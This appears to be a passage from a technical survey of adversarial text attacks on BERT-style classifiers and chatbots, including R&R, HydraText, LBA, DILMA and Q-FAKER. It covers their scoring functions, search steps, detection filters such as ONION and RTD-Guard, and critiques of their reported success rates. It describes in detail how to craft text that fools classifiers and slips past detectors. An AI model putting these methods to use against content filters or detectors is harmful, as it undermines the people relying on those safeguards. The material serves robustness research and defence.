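GBDA follows gradients, so it needs full access to the classifier. Rewrite and Rollback (R&R) also optimises a weighted sum of fluency, similarity and misclassification, but it works by trial and error and needs only the classifier's probability for each class. Lei Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, a group based at MIT, introduced it in *R&R* (2021). They argue that earlier attacks choose each edit for how well it misleads the classifier, which makes the text less fluent and less similar to the original. R&R will also try an edit that has no effect on the classifier yet if it makes the text more fluent or closer to the original.

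R&R changes a few words at a time, but it is a sentence-level attack in that it scores every change by its effect on the whole text.

### One round of the search

The attack starts from the original text and repeats the following steps.

1. Mask a span of the text.
2. Draw new words for the gap from a language model, weighted by word similarity.
3. Compute the critique score of the resulting text.
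4. Accept the new text or go back to the previous one, depending on the two scores.
5. Every so often, undo the edits that the misclassification does not need.

The weighting in step 2 makes R&R less likely to choose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, as GBDA did when it changed "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona". Suppose the original word in "This film is ___" was "good", and the language model gives "great" and "over" the same probability. If the similarity weights are 0.8 for "great" and 0.1 for "over", R&R is eight times as likely to draw "great". The weighting is less effective at excluding antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and many word vectors place them close together.

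### The critique score

The critique score has three parts, one each for fluency, similarity and misclassification:

$$C(x') = -5\,P(x') \;-\; 20\,\max\big(0.95 - s(x, x'),\ 0\big) \;-\; 2\,g(x')$$

Here $P$ is a penalty for high perplexity, $s$ is the cosine similarity between the USE embeddings of the original and altered texts, and $g$ is the true class's lead over the most probable other class, in log-probability. A lead of 1.0 means the true class is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up under the classifier. All three parts of the score are penalties, so a higher score is better.

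The weights (5, 20 and 2) determine how the search trades one goal against another. Cutting the true class's lead by 1.0 gains 2 points, enough to offset a drop of 0.1 in similarity below 0.95. The similarity term is a soft constraint that penalises only values below 0.95, so a text at 0.96 scores no worse than one at 0.99. Someone has to choose the weights before the search begins, which HydraText later avoided by keeping success and imperceptibility as separate objectives.

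### Accepting a worse sentence

If the new text $x'$ scores at least as well as the current text $x_t$, R&R accepts it. If it scores worse, R&R may accept it anyway:

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \min\Big(1,\ e^{\,C(x') - C(x_t)}\Big)$$

Suppose the current text has a similarity of 0.95, the true class leads by 1.0, and perplexity does not change.

| New similarity | New lead of the true class | Cost in similarity | Gain on the classifier | Change in score | Chance of acceptance |
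|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.14 |

R&R keeps the edit in the third row a quarter of the time, even though it lowers similarity and gains nothing in return. A search that accepts only improvements would miss some good rewrites that take two steps, because the first step makes the text worse. For example, a new noun may not fit until the verb changes too.

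The rule has the form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method from the 1950s for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. Before R&R, *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) used the same kind of sampling in a text attack, with one term for fluency and another for fooling the classifier. It also introduced a white-box variant that uses gradients to propose better replacements.

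### Rolling back

If a search tolerates useless edits, the text may contain several changes from earlier rounds that no longer contribute anything by the time the classifier mislabels it. Each of these may make the text less similar to the original or make the attack easier for a reader to notice. The rollback step restores the original words wherever the text stays misclassified without the edit.

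Suppose a news item has three edits and a similarity of 0.93, too low to count as a success. If the misclassification depends on only one edit, and undoing each of the other two raises similarity by 0.015, the item ends at 0.96 and passes. A greedy attack needs rollback less because each edit had some effect on the classifier when it was made, but a later, stronger edit can still make an earlier one redundant.

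### Success at a similarity of 0.95

Lei Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the misclassified text had a USE similarity of at least 0.95. Against BERT on AG News, R&R succeeded on 54.1% of items, compared with 16.8% for TextFooler and 28.8% for CLARE, which uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words. *R&R*, as published in 2022, reports that the attack beat the best earlier method over five datasets by 16.2, 12.8 and 14.0 percentage points on three classifier architectures.

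Those figures depend heavily on the threshold. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, reran CLARE and TextFooler on AG News with a threshold of 0.8.

| Attack on BERT, AG News | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| R&R | no figure in the later paper | 54.1% |

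TextFooler loses about three-quarters of its successes between the two columns, and CLARE loses about two-thirds. The columns come from different papers, whose BERT classifiers may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. CLARE appears nearly perfect at 0.8 but fails on most items at 0.95.

R&R has a built-in advantage in the right-hand column because its similarity penalty starts at exactly 0.95, the threshold used there, while TextFooler was designed for a looser limit. I wouldn't exactly call this unfair, since the attack is meant to optimise for the constraint. But the ranking may not hold at 0.8, where CLARE already reaches 84.4% and there is much less room to improve on it.

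At the looser threshold, the rewriting itself may not matter much. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues noticed that 38.6% of CLARE's successes on AG News, and 17.0% of TextFooler's, changed only one word. Often it was the same word. Inserting "online" into business news, for example, repeatedly led the classifier to label it as technology news. They then measured, for every word in BERT's vocabulary, the share of texts whose classification could be flipped by substituting that word for a single word in the text. On AG News, 95% of the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1% of words could each flip at least 38.7%. Their attack, which tries only the 50 most effective words and changes one word per text, reached 82.7% at the 0.8 threshold. However, finding those 50 words requires gradients, so someone with access to the model has to do it first.

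That attack reuses the ingredients of the critique score, but only to choose among candidates that already fool the classifier. It picks the one with the highest

$$3\,\cos\big(H(x'), H(x)\big) - 20\,\frac{PPL(x')}{PPL(x)},$$

where $H$ is the USE embedding. With these weights a 3% rise in perplexity costs as much as a drop in similarity from 1.0 to 0.8. Similarity hardly counts, whereas in R&R it carries the largest weight of the three. Neither paper's weights come from asking readers what bothers them.

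### What readers thought

Human raters preferred R&R's sentences to those of the other attacks on four of the five datasets. On hate speech, they rated R&R's sentences lower, although the automatic scores were good.

The automatic scores are weak evidence because R&R optimises perplexity and USE similarity. Hate speech may be hard to attack because so much depends on a few abusive words. Their replacements must lead the classifier to label the text harmless while a reader still recognises it as abuse, and a fluent, roughly similar word will often fail both requirements. Established word-substitution attacks lost most of the abusive meaning in Chen and colleagues' experiments on abusive tweets, which is consistent with this explanation.

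### A filter that checks one word at a time

Defenders can use perplexity too. ONION is a filter built to catch backdoor triggers, which are words that a tampered classifier has learned to respond to. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), ONION deletes each token in turn and measures how much the text's perplexity under GPT-2 changes. A large change suggests that the deleted token did not belong. A perplexity filter of this kind reduced R&R's success rate on AG News from 54.1% to 22.3%.

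This happens even though R&R penalises perplexity, because the penalty applies to the whole text, where one strange word has little effect. In an AG News item of average length (43 words), replacing a word with one a thousand times less probable raises perplexity by only about 17%. ONION, however, compares the effects of deleting different words. Deleting the strange word lowers perplexity by about 15%, while deleting most of its neighbours changes it very little.

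Even so, 22.3% is more than TextFooler achieved without a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could also add its word-by-word measure to the critique score, though this would slow the search. ONION doesn't need to be trained on example attacks, unlike the detectors that later work used against the sentence generators DILMA and Q-FAKER.

### Averages over different sentences

Attack papers usually report the average perplexity of the successful adversarial texts. Comparing two attacks by this average can rank them in the wrong order, because each attack succeeds on a different set of texts.

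In an invented example, attack A succeeds on two plain news items and raises the perplexity of each from 25 to 30. Attack B succeeds on the same two items and raises them only to 28. It also succeeds on two difficult items, which it raises from 100 to 112. A's average is 30 and B's is 70, so A appears far more fluent. B is the better attack, because it succeeds on more items and raises perplexity less on the two that both attacks changed. Its average is higher only because it includes the difficult items, which started at 100.

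The effect is substantial in practice. In *R&R*, the original texts that the compared attacks altered had different average log perplexities, 3.24 and 3.94. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 26 and 51, so one set of texts had about twice the perplexity of the other before the attacks changed anything.

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) tunes all the attacks to the same success rate before comparing the quality of their output, so that no attack is penalised for succeeding more often. However, two attacks with equal success rates can still succeed on different texts. Dividing each text's perplexity by that of its original, as the single-word attack does, helps more. Comparing only the texts on which both attacks succeed also helps more, but it leaves out the hard texts, where the better attack has its advantage. Average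 similarity also depends on which texts each attack succeeds on, as do human ratings when the raters see each attack's own successes.

### The case against USE similarity

Everything above treats a USE similarity of 0.95 as a sign that the meaning is preserved. Herel (2022) disputes this in *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, a master's thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Herel agrees that raising the threshold to 0.95, as Morris and colleagues proposed, makes changed meanings rarer, but considers this impractical because too many successful attacks are lost. On this view, the problem is more the encoder than the threshold.

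The thesis grew into a paper by Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. The paper attributes the problem to how encoders are trained. USE is trained largely to predict a sentence from the surrounding text, and words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. For "This movie is so good", USE gives "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90 and "This movie is so tasty" 0.89. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the "tasty" sentence, which is odd but still praise, also accepts the "bad" one.

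Herel and colleagues also checked how often this matters. They ran TextFooler with USE against RoBERTa classifiers and had five annotators score up to 100 pairs of texts per dataset. The annotators rated similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 4 and were instructed to ignore typos and bad grammar. A pair counted as having kept its meaning if its average score was at least 2.5.

| Dataset | Success as usually counted | Success with meaning kept | Share of successes lost |
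|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

The published abstract says that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but by these figures that is too low for Yelp. Yelp reviews are also by far the longest texts of the four, which fits the idea that a single vector for a whole text hides a change to one decisive word.

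This counts against R&R less than it first seems to. TextFooler's usual similarity limit is looser, and the "good" and "bad" pair would fail at 0.95. Herel and colleagues tested the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues had proposed, which also uses USE. It succeeded on only 2.6% of hate speech tweets, but about nine in ten of those successes kept their meaning. That version also checks grammar and is stricter about individual words, so the result is not due to USE alone. R&R's 54.1% on AG News also weakens the argument that nobody can run a useful attack at 0.95, since a search that takes similarity into account from the start can do so even though TextFooler cannot.

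The objection does apply to the search itself. R&R penalises swapping "good" for "bad" in Herel's sentence by 1 point, because the resulting similarity of 0.90 is 0.05 below the threshold. Against a sentiment classifier, the swap offsets this penalty once it cuts the true class's lead by 0.5, and it would normally cut it by far more. The final check at 0.95 rejects the short sentence. In a long review, the same swap barely changes the vector, so it may well pass, and the classifier's correct change of answer is then counted as a success. The 54.1% is therefore best read as an upper bound on the share of items where R&R fooled BERT and kept the meaning.

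Annotators for the 2024 paper instead judged whether texts that had passed at 0.8 kept their original label. On AG News, 80% of TextFooler's texts and 82% of CLARE's did. On film reviews, the figures were 69% and 83%. TextFooler therefore lost the label in 31% of its film reviews, while Herel and colleagues found that it lost the meaning in 57%. The classifiers and settings differed, but some gap is to be expected because a review's meaning can change while the review stays positive.

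### Replacing the encoder

Herel and colleagues propose an encoder that averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives the "bad" sentence a similarity of 0.63 and the "tasty" one 0.95. When this encoder replaced USE, TextFooler's rate of successful attacks that kept the meaning rose to 30.7% on offensive tweets, 45.9% on hate speech, 61.4% on film reviews and 36.7% on Yelp. The improvement is clear, but more than half of the counted successes on offensive tweets and Yelp still changed the meaning. The gain was largest on Yelp, and one of the seven classifiers had also been trained on Yelp reviews. On reviews, the encoder is partly a second sentiment classifier, and it filters out candidates that change its sentiment prediction.

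*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) rejects both USE similarity and BERTScore for similar reasons and uses a large language model to judge similarity. Such a judge tolerates more variation in wording, but it is also another neural network that the search can exploit.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses cosine similarity during the search because it takes little compute, then applies a stricter test at the end, which requires the original and altered texts to entail each other. The paper targets chatbots' answers to questions rather than classifiers, but here too a loose similarity threshold inflated the apparent success rate. At a cosine threshold of 0.75, every attack appeared to succeed, but the entailment test then rejected 93.3% of the results. At 0.80, it rejected 85.7%. Apparent successes became noticeably rarer only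 at 0.99, where a much larger share of them passed the test.

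## HydraText: success and imperceptibility as separate objectives

A weighted sum such as R&R's critique score fixes the relative importance of success and imperceptibility before anyone knows which combinations of the two are possible for a particular text. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora find fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences in advance.

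A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable candidate whatever the weights are. Suppose a search has found a third rewrite, C, besides the invented candidates A and B from the first section. Lower is better in every column:

| Rewrite | Loss | Noticeability | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
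| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

C has a lower total than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than B only if λ is below 0.5, so no value of λ gives C the lowest total. But an attacker might well want C as a compromise, because it is harder to notice than A and fools the classifier better than B.

Lecture notes by de Weck and Willcox at MIT list this among the drawbacks of weighted sums. According to a theorem in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024), each non-dominated solution of a convex problem can be found with some choice of weights. Choosing words is a discrete problem, so the theorem does not cover it.

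Pareto optimisation, the name for keeping every non-dominated candidate, would retain all three and leave the choice until after the search.

### What HydraText optimises

HydraText is a black-box attack that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, built on this idea. It substitutes single words but scores whole sentences. If the attacker can see class scores, it maximises three quantities:

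$$f_1(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(x') \ne y \\ 1 - P(y \mid x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$f_2(x') = -m(x'), \qquad f_3(x') = \cos\big(\mathrm{USE}(x'), \mathrm{USE}(x)\big)$$

Here $P(y \mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the true class and $m(x')$ is the number of replaced words. Because $f_1$ is capped at 1, a text that barely fools the classifier scores as high as one that fools it completely.

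If only the predicted label is visible, the first objective becomes

$$f_1(x') = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if } h(x') \ne y \\ m(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For failed texts, $f_1$ now favours replacing more words and $f_2$ favours replacing fewer. As a result, no failed text dominates another with a different number of replacements, so the search keeps both. Liu and colleagues had observed in a greedy attack on four film reviews that texts with more replaced words tended to be closer to misclassification, so the count is a crude substitute for the missing score.

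HydraText compares candidates on $f_1$ and $f_2$, and uses the third objective, similarity, only to break ties. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that similarity fell as the number of replaced words rose. Under this rule, however, a successful text with one replaced word and a similarity of 0.60 beats a successful text with two replaced words and a similarity of 0.95. The objectives don't prevent "good" from being replaced with "bad", so HydraText relies on its lists of substitutes to exclude such swaps. The lists contain synonyms in the label-only version, and words that share the same sememes (basic units of meaning) in the score-based version.

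### The search and the final choice

The search starts with a set that contains only the original text, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a text from the set at random.
2. Make three variants of it: replace one more word, restore one original word, and exchange one replacement for another.
3. Add each variant to the set unless a text already there dominates it, and remove any texts that the variant makes redundant.

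HydraText stops after 2,000 rounds, or once it has tried every one-word change to the text with the highest $f_1$. It then returns that text.

The set can never hold more than one successful text, so HydraText doesn't need to weight the objectives at the end. Any two successful texts have the same $f_1$, so the one with fewer replaced words eliminates the other, and similarity decides if the counts are equal. In effect, HydraText prioritises success, then fewer replaced words, then similarity.

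The failed texts in the set are still useful as starting points. Suppose the set contains a successful text with five replaced words and a failed one with three. Replacing one more word in the failed text gives a text with four replacements, and if that one fools the classifier, it displaces the text with five. R&R removes unnecessary edits by undoing them, whereas HydraText can also reach a smaller set of edits by adding to a failed text that has fewer.

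### Results and readers' ratings

Liu and colleagues attacked 44,237 texts from five datasets. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label and replaced no more than 25% of the words. They did not require a minimum similarity to the original text. The table gives their results for BERT on AG News. PSO is a search method modelled on swarms, and GADe is a label-only attack that starts from a randomly altered, misclassified text and works back towards the original.

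| Attack | Output visible | Success | Words changed | USE similarity | GPT-2 perplexity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 57.5% | 12.9% | 0.65 | 360 | 338 |
| PSO | scores | 66.4% | 13.6% | 0.61 | 387 | 5,126 |
| HydraText | scores | 75.0% | 11.7% | 0.68 | 219 | 1,357 |
| GADe | label only | 91.3% | 11.9% | 0.69 | 350 | 3,425 |
| HydraText | label only | 96.3% | 8.7% | 0.73 | 292 | 3,804 |

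HydraText directly optimises the number of changed words and similarity, so perplexity is a fairer check of imperceptibility. When attacks could see the classifier's scores, HydraText's outputs had the lowest perplexity in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier. It achieved this without sacrificing attack success, but needed about four times as many queries as TextFooler on AG News.

Oddly, HydraText succeeded more often with access only to the classifier's labels than with access to its scores. The two versions used different lists of substitutes, and the label-only version searched for longer. Either difference could matter more than access to the scores, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

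Five volunteers, all film fans, then judged 400 film reviews altered in attacks on BERT. They labelled each review as positive or negative and rated it from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written), with 3 for "not sure".

| Attack | Kept its label | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| GADe | 63.0% | 2.96 |
| PSO | 66.7% | 3.18 |
| HydraText | 77.8% | 3.59 |

HydraText did best on the naturalness question, which comes close to measuring suspiciousness. However, the published comparison has no ratings for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how far HydraText's score of 3.59 falls short of ordinary writing. For more than a fifth of HydraText's reviews, the majority of volunteers also disagreed with the original label.

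The published sentences vary in the same way. HydraText's change from "a solid performance" to "a dependable performance" is hard to fault, while PSO turns the same phrase into "a much performance". But HydraText also changes "a thoroughly entertaining comedy" to "a thoroughly comical comedy", and "a terrific date movie" to "a glamorous date movie", which is no longer clearly praise.

### The genetic attack of 2020

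Before HydraText, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) had already developed a text attack with three objectives, in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*. Their genetic algorithm kept a population of candidates, mixed parts of the better ones and made random changes. The objectives were the change in the classifier's output, the overlap with the original's words in the same positions, and the similarity of sentence embeddings. Some versions of the attack also added typing errors.

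Here the first objective has no ceiling at success, so many successful texts can survive together. Mathai and colleagues chose among them by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{word overlap} \times \text{similarity}}{L^{1.2}},$$

where $L$ is a perplexity-based loss from a language model. The fixed exchange rate is therefore back, only later in the process. Fluency also has no influence on the search until this last step, when the population may no longer contain a fluent candidate. Liu and colleagues criticise the final weighting and describe the attack's results as significantly worse than those of single-objective attacks. Its victims were all LSTMs, an older kind of network, and its most successful version averaged 66% on short film reviews and 36% on long ones.

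Mathai and colleagues showed pairs of original and altered texts to 34 students and researchers with a computer science background. Users gave both texts the same label 94% of the time, which is evidence of label preservation, but the abstract describes this figure as how often users could not tell the texts apart. 85% judged that the two texts meant the same. Average ratings for naturalness and grammar were 3.2 for altered texts and 3.5 for originals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mathai and colleagues do not report asking users which text a computer had changed.

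Choosing from a set afterwards makes more sense when the objectives are averages over many texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) searched for sequences of three existing attacks, where each attack tries the texts on which the previous ones failed. It found 11 non-dominated sequences that trade success rate against the share of words changed, and selected the one closest to an ideal point with the best value of both objectives. That rule also implies an exchange rate between the objectives, but it takes the observed range of trades into account.

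### When the metrics disagree with each other

An attack that treats success and noticeability as separate objectives still needs a definition of noticeability. A count of changed words and a fluency metric can favour different texts, because the smallest possible set of replacements may fit the sentence badly, and making it more fluent may take more changes.

LBA, a label-only attack from July 2026, has published figures that show this conflict. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, designed it to work with few queries. Like R&R, it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, and it rates quality by a weighted sum of four measures. They tried six settings of the weights against BERT on film reviews:

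| Weight on USE similarity | Weight on fewer changed words | Weight on grammar | Weight on perplexity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.23% | 228 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 13.67% | 252 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **15.52%** | **189** |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.89% | 220 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **12.41%** | **207** |
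| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.46% | 219 |

The second row probably contains a misprint, since its weights add up to 1.6 and the paper describes the setting as favouring similarity. Only the two settings in bold are non-dominated. The one that changes 12.41% of words beats the four settings not in bold on both measures, but the one that changes 15.52% has a lower perplexity. In a 20-word review, that means changing about 3.1 words instead of 2.5 for about 9% lower perplexity.

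Shixin Guo and colleagues chose 12.41% as the best trade-off, but they did not ask readers which setting they would notice more. The differences may also be partly noise. The last three settings give grammar and perplexity identical weights, yet perplexity goes from 220 to 207 and back up to 219.

A text that no reader would accept can also score well on the metrics. In one of LBA's published examples, a 48-word restaurant review praises the service as "top notch and prompt". LBA changes "notch" to "buttocks" and "prompt" to "uneducated" (or "expeditious", according to the paper's text), and a Llama 2 chatbot then labels the review as negative. The paper presents the result as more similar to the original and more fluent than the output of other label-only attacks. That may be true, since the others changed many more words, and one of them produced "top gouge". But a reader would notice "top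 buttocks" at once, while two changed words out of 48 have little effect on a measure that averages over the whole text.

Attacks with much better metrics did not necessarily preserve the label better, either. With the smallest query budget on film reviews, LBA changed 14.0% of words and had a perplexity of 209, while the older attack TextHoaxer changed 21.6% and had a perplexity of 304. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's. It rated only 38.0% and 34.5%, respectively, as fully understandable. In a separate test with a larger budget, ten volunteers labelled LBA's short film reviews correctly 70.4% of the time and long reviews 90.6% of the time.

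### GAversary: leaving noticeability out

GAversary, a genetic attack from June 2026, returns to a single objective. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) score each candidate only by how close it brings the classifier to a mistake. They try to preserve meaning by using word vectors to choose substitutes, and leave a penalty for replacements to future work.

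On film reviews, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while the earlier attack BAE lowered it to 36.5%. (The paper's headline result, a fall from 76.8% to 5.8%, is for an older and weaker type of classifier.) But GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, against 13.7% for BAE, and used 133 queries instead of 63. Despite the extra changes, USE similarity was almost the same, at 0.84 for GAversary and 0.85 for BAE.

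The changes are noticeable partly because of how the search begins and ends. Each starting candidate already has up to five replaced words, a quarter of an average review in this dataset, and the search stops at the first success without trying to restore any of the original words. One altered review describes "a emphatic , naturally whopping piece of low-budget filmmaking".

The extra changes do not seem necessary for success. HydraText, with access to scores, succeeded against BERT on 86% of film reviews while changing 10.8% of the words, whereas GAversary's figures imply a success rate of about 77%. The comparison is rough because HydraText used about twice as many queries and the two papers used different substitutes.

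Comparing their similarity scores would be riskier still, because reported scores for the same attack vary widely. HydraText averaged 0.70 on those reviews, compared with GAversary's 0.84. For TextFooler against BERT on the same dataset, Liu and colleagues report a USE similarity of 0.60, while Shixin Guo and colleagues report 0.85 in their largest-budget test, although TextFooler changed about 15% of the words in both cases.

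## DILMA and Q-FAKER: sentence generators tested against detectors

A text that fools a classifier may also have to get past a reader and a detector, which are different tasks. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler until people agreed that its texts kept their meaning. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, at a setting that raised false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts, caught all of the stricter version's texts on AG News and 97.5% of the original's. A detector based on GPT-2 perplexity caught 31% of the stricter version's texts and 70% of the original's.

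DILMA and Q-FAKER use a language model to write new text, whereas TextFooler and HydraText replace words with substitutes from lists. The DILMA and Q-FAKER papers both report that the resulting text is hard for detectors to catch.

### What a detector receives

Some detectors need only the text, like the perplexity filter used against R&R. Others also query the victim classifier, and some need its gradients or internal vectors. RTD-Guard finds the five most suspicious tokens with ELECTRA, a transformer trained to spot tokens that another model had replaced. It then masks those tokens and checks how much the victim's confidence changes.

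The detector in the Q-FAKER experiments comes from Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* It removes each word $x_i$ in turn and records by how much the originally predicted class $y^*$ still leads:

$$WDR(x_i) = \phi(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{k \ne y^*} \phi(x \setminus x_i)_k$$

A negative value means the prediction flips without that word. In one example, an attack changes "the worst trash" to "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" to "a silly joke", so that the classifier labels a hostile review as positive. Removing "tough" gives −3.64, because the negative class scores highest again. In the original review, removing "worst" gives 3.43, so the prediction stays negative.

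A small classifier then learns to recognise altered texts from the sorted list of these values. Mosca and colleagues trained one version on 3,000 film reviews, half of them altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

Papers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random altered text a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Zhu and colleagues report these values for AG News:

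| Detector | TextFooler | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.886 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| Word removal (Mosca and colleagues) | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| RTD-Guard | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.975 |

A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when few texts are altered. For example, if 1 in 100 texts is altered, and a detector flags 98% of the altered texts and 10% of the ordinary ones, then out of 10,000 texts it flags 98 altered ones and 990 ordinary ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

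All the attacks in the table replace individual words. Zhu and colleagues left out sentence-level attacks because they think such attacks have low success rates and produce text with poor similarity to the original.

The performance of a detector trained on adversarial examples also depends on which attack produced them. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, trained a detector on DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered texts caught, was 0.94 on that attack but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack. Training on texts from either BERT-Attack or TextFooler gave 0.84 on BERT-Attack. This suggests that a detector mainly needs retraining when a new attack differs in kind from the ones it has seen, as an attack that writes whole stretches of text probably does.

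### DILMA: fine-tuning a language model for each sentence

DILMA (Differentiable Language Model Attack) starts from a masked language model. For each sentence, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, repeat the following steps:

1. The language model reads the original and gives a probability for every token at each position.
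2. The attack draws a new sentence with a version of the Gumbel-softmax method that GBDA also uses.
3. A substitute classifier scores the new sentence, and a second network estimates its distance from the original.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the last layers of the language model to lower the loss.
5. The attack draws candidate sentences from the adjusted model.

As in GBDA, the draws at different positions are independent of each other.

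The substitute classifier is an LSTM that stands in for the victim, a RoBERTa model, so the search needs no queries to the victim. The setup still favours the attacker, because the LSTM was trained on half of the victim's training data, and Fursov and colleagues tuned the attack's settings for a score that depends on the victim's outputs.

Edit distance has no useful gradient because it changes in whole-number steps. The attack replaces it with Deep Levenshtein, a neural network that estimates the word-level edit distance between two texts. Fursov and colleagues trained it on about two million pairs of texts with known distances. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and a final layer predicts the distance from the two vectors, their absolute difference and their product. This estimate changes smoothly, so gradients can pass through it to the language model.

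The loss is

$$L = \beta\,\big(1 - DL(x', x)\big)^2 - \log\big(1 - C_y(x')\big),$$

where $DL$ is the estimated distance and $C_y$ is the substitute's probability for the true class. The first term is smallest at exactly one edit, so an unchanged sentence costs as much as one with two edits. After that the cost rises quickly. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence with three edits that brings the true class down to 50% has a loss of 4 + 0.69 = 4.69. A sentence with one edit has a slightly lower loss, 4.61, even if the substitute is still 99% sure of the correct label. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so it is unclear how strict the attack was in practice.

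At the end, DILMA returns the sentence that fools the substitute with the fewest edits. If none fools it, DILMA returns the one for which the substitute gives the true class the lowest probability.

Neither the loss nor this choice includes a measure of meaning or fluency. The language model is supposed to preserve both, with mixed results. "Help me call a cab" becomes "help me find a taxi", a good paraphrase. But "flat, misguided comedy" becomes "witty and misguide good comedy", which breaks the grammar and turns a complaint into something closer to praise.

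### How hard DILMA's sentences are to detect

Fursov and colleagues used four datasets of short texts. Their detector was another LSTM, which took only the text as input. They trained it on 10,000 original and adversarial texts, apparently separately for each attack, though they do not state this explicitly. If so, the detector had already been trained on DILMA's outputs. Each cell below gives the victim's accuracy after the attack, followed by the detector's AUC. HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose replacements.

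| Attack | AG News | Dialogue requests | SST-2 film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| HotFlip | 0.94 / 0.43 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.46 |
| PWWS | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| DILMA, no distance term | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| DILMA, with distance term | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.52 |

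DILMA harmed the victim classifier most on all four datasets, but the claim that its outputs are hard to detect holds for only two of them. The detector did far better than chance on AG News, and on SST-2 DILMA was no harder to detect than PWWS. The detector's AUC was lowest for HotFlip on three datasets. Fursov and colleagues attribute this to HotFlip's smaller and more careful changes, but HotFlip also barely affected the victim classifier on those datasets.

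The detector's AUC of 0.43 on dialogue requests means that it tended to rank ordinary texts as more suspicious than altered ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.57. It most likely learned patterns that did not carry over to the test texts. A small LSTM's failure to learn is weak evidence that the sentences are hard for software in general to detect.

A stronger detector might do much better. DILMA draws its words from a masked language model, and ELECTRA was trained to spot replacements from such a model. RTD-Guard therefore looks well suited to detecting DILMA's output, although Zhu and colleagues did not test it on any sentence generator.

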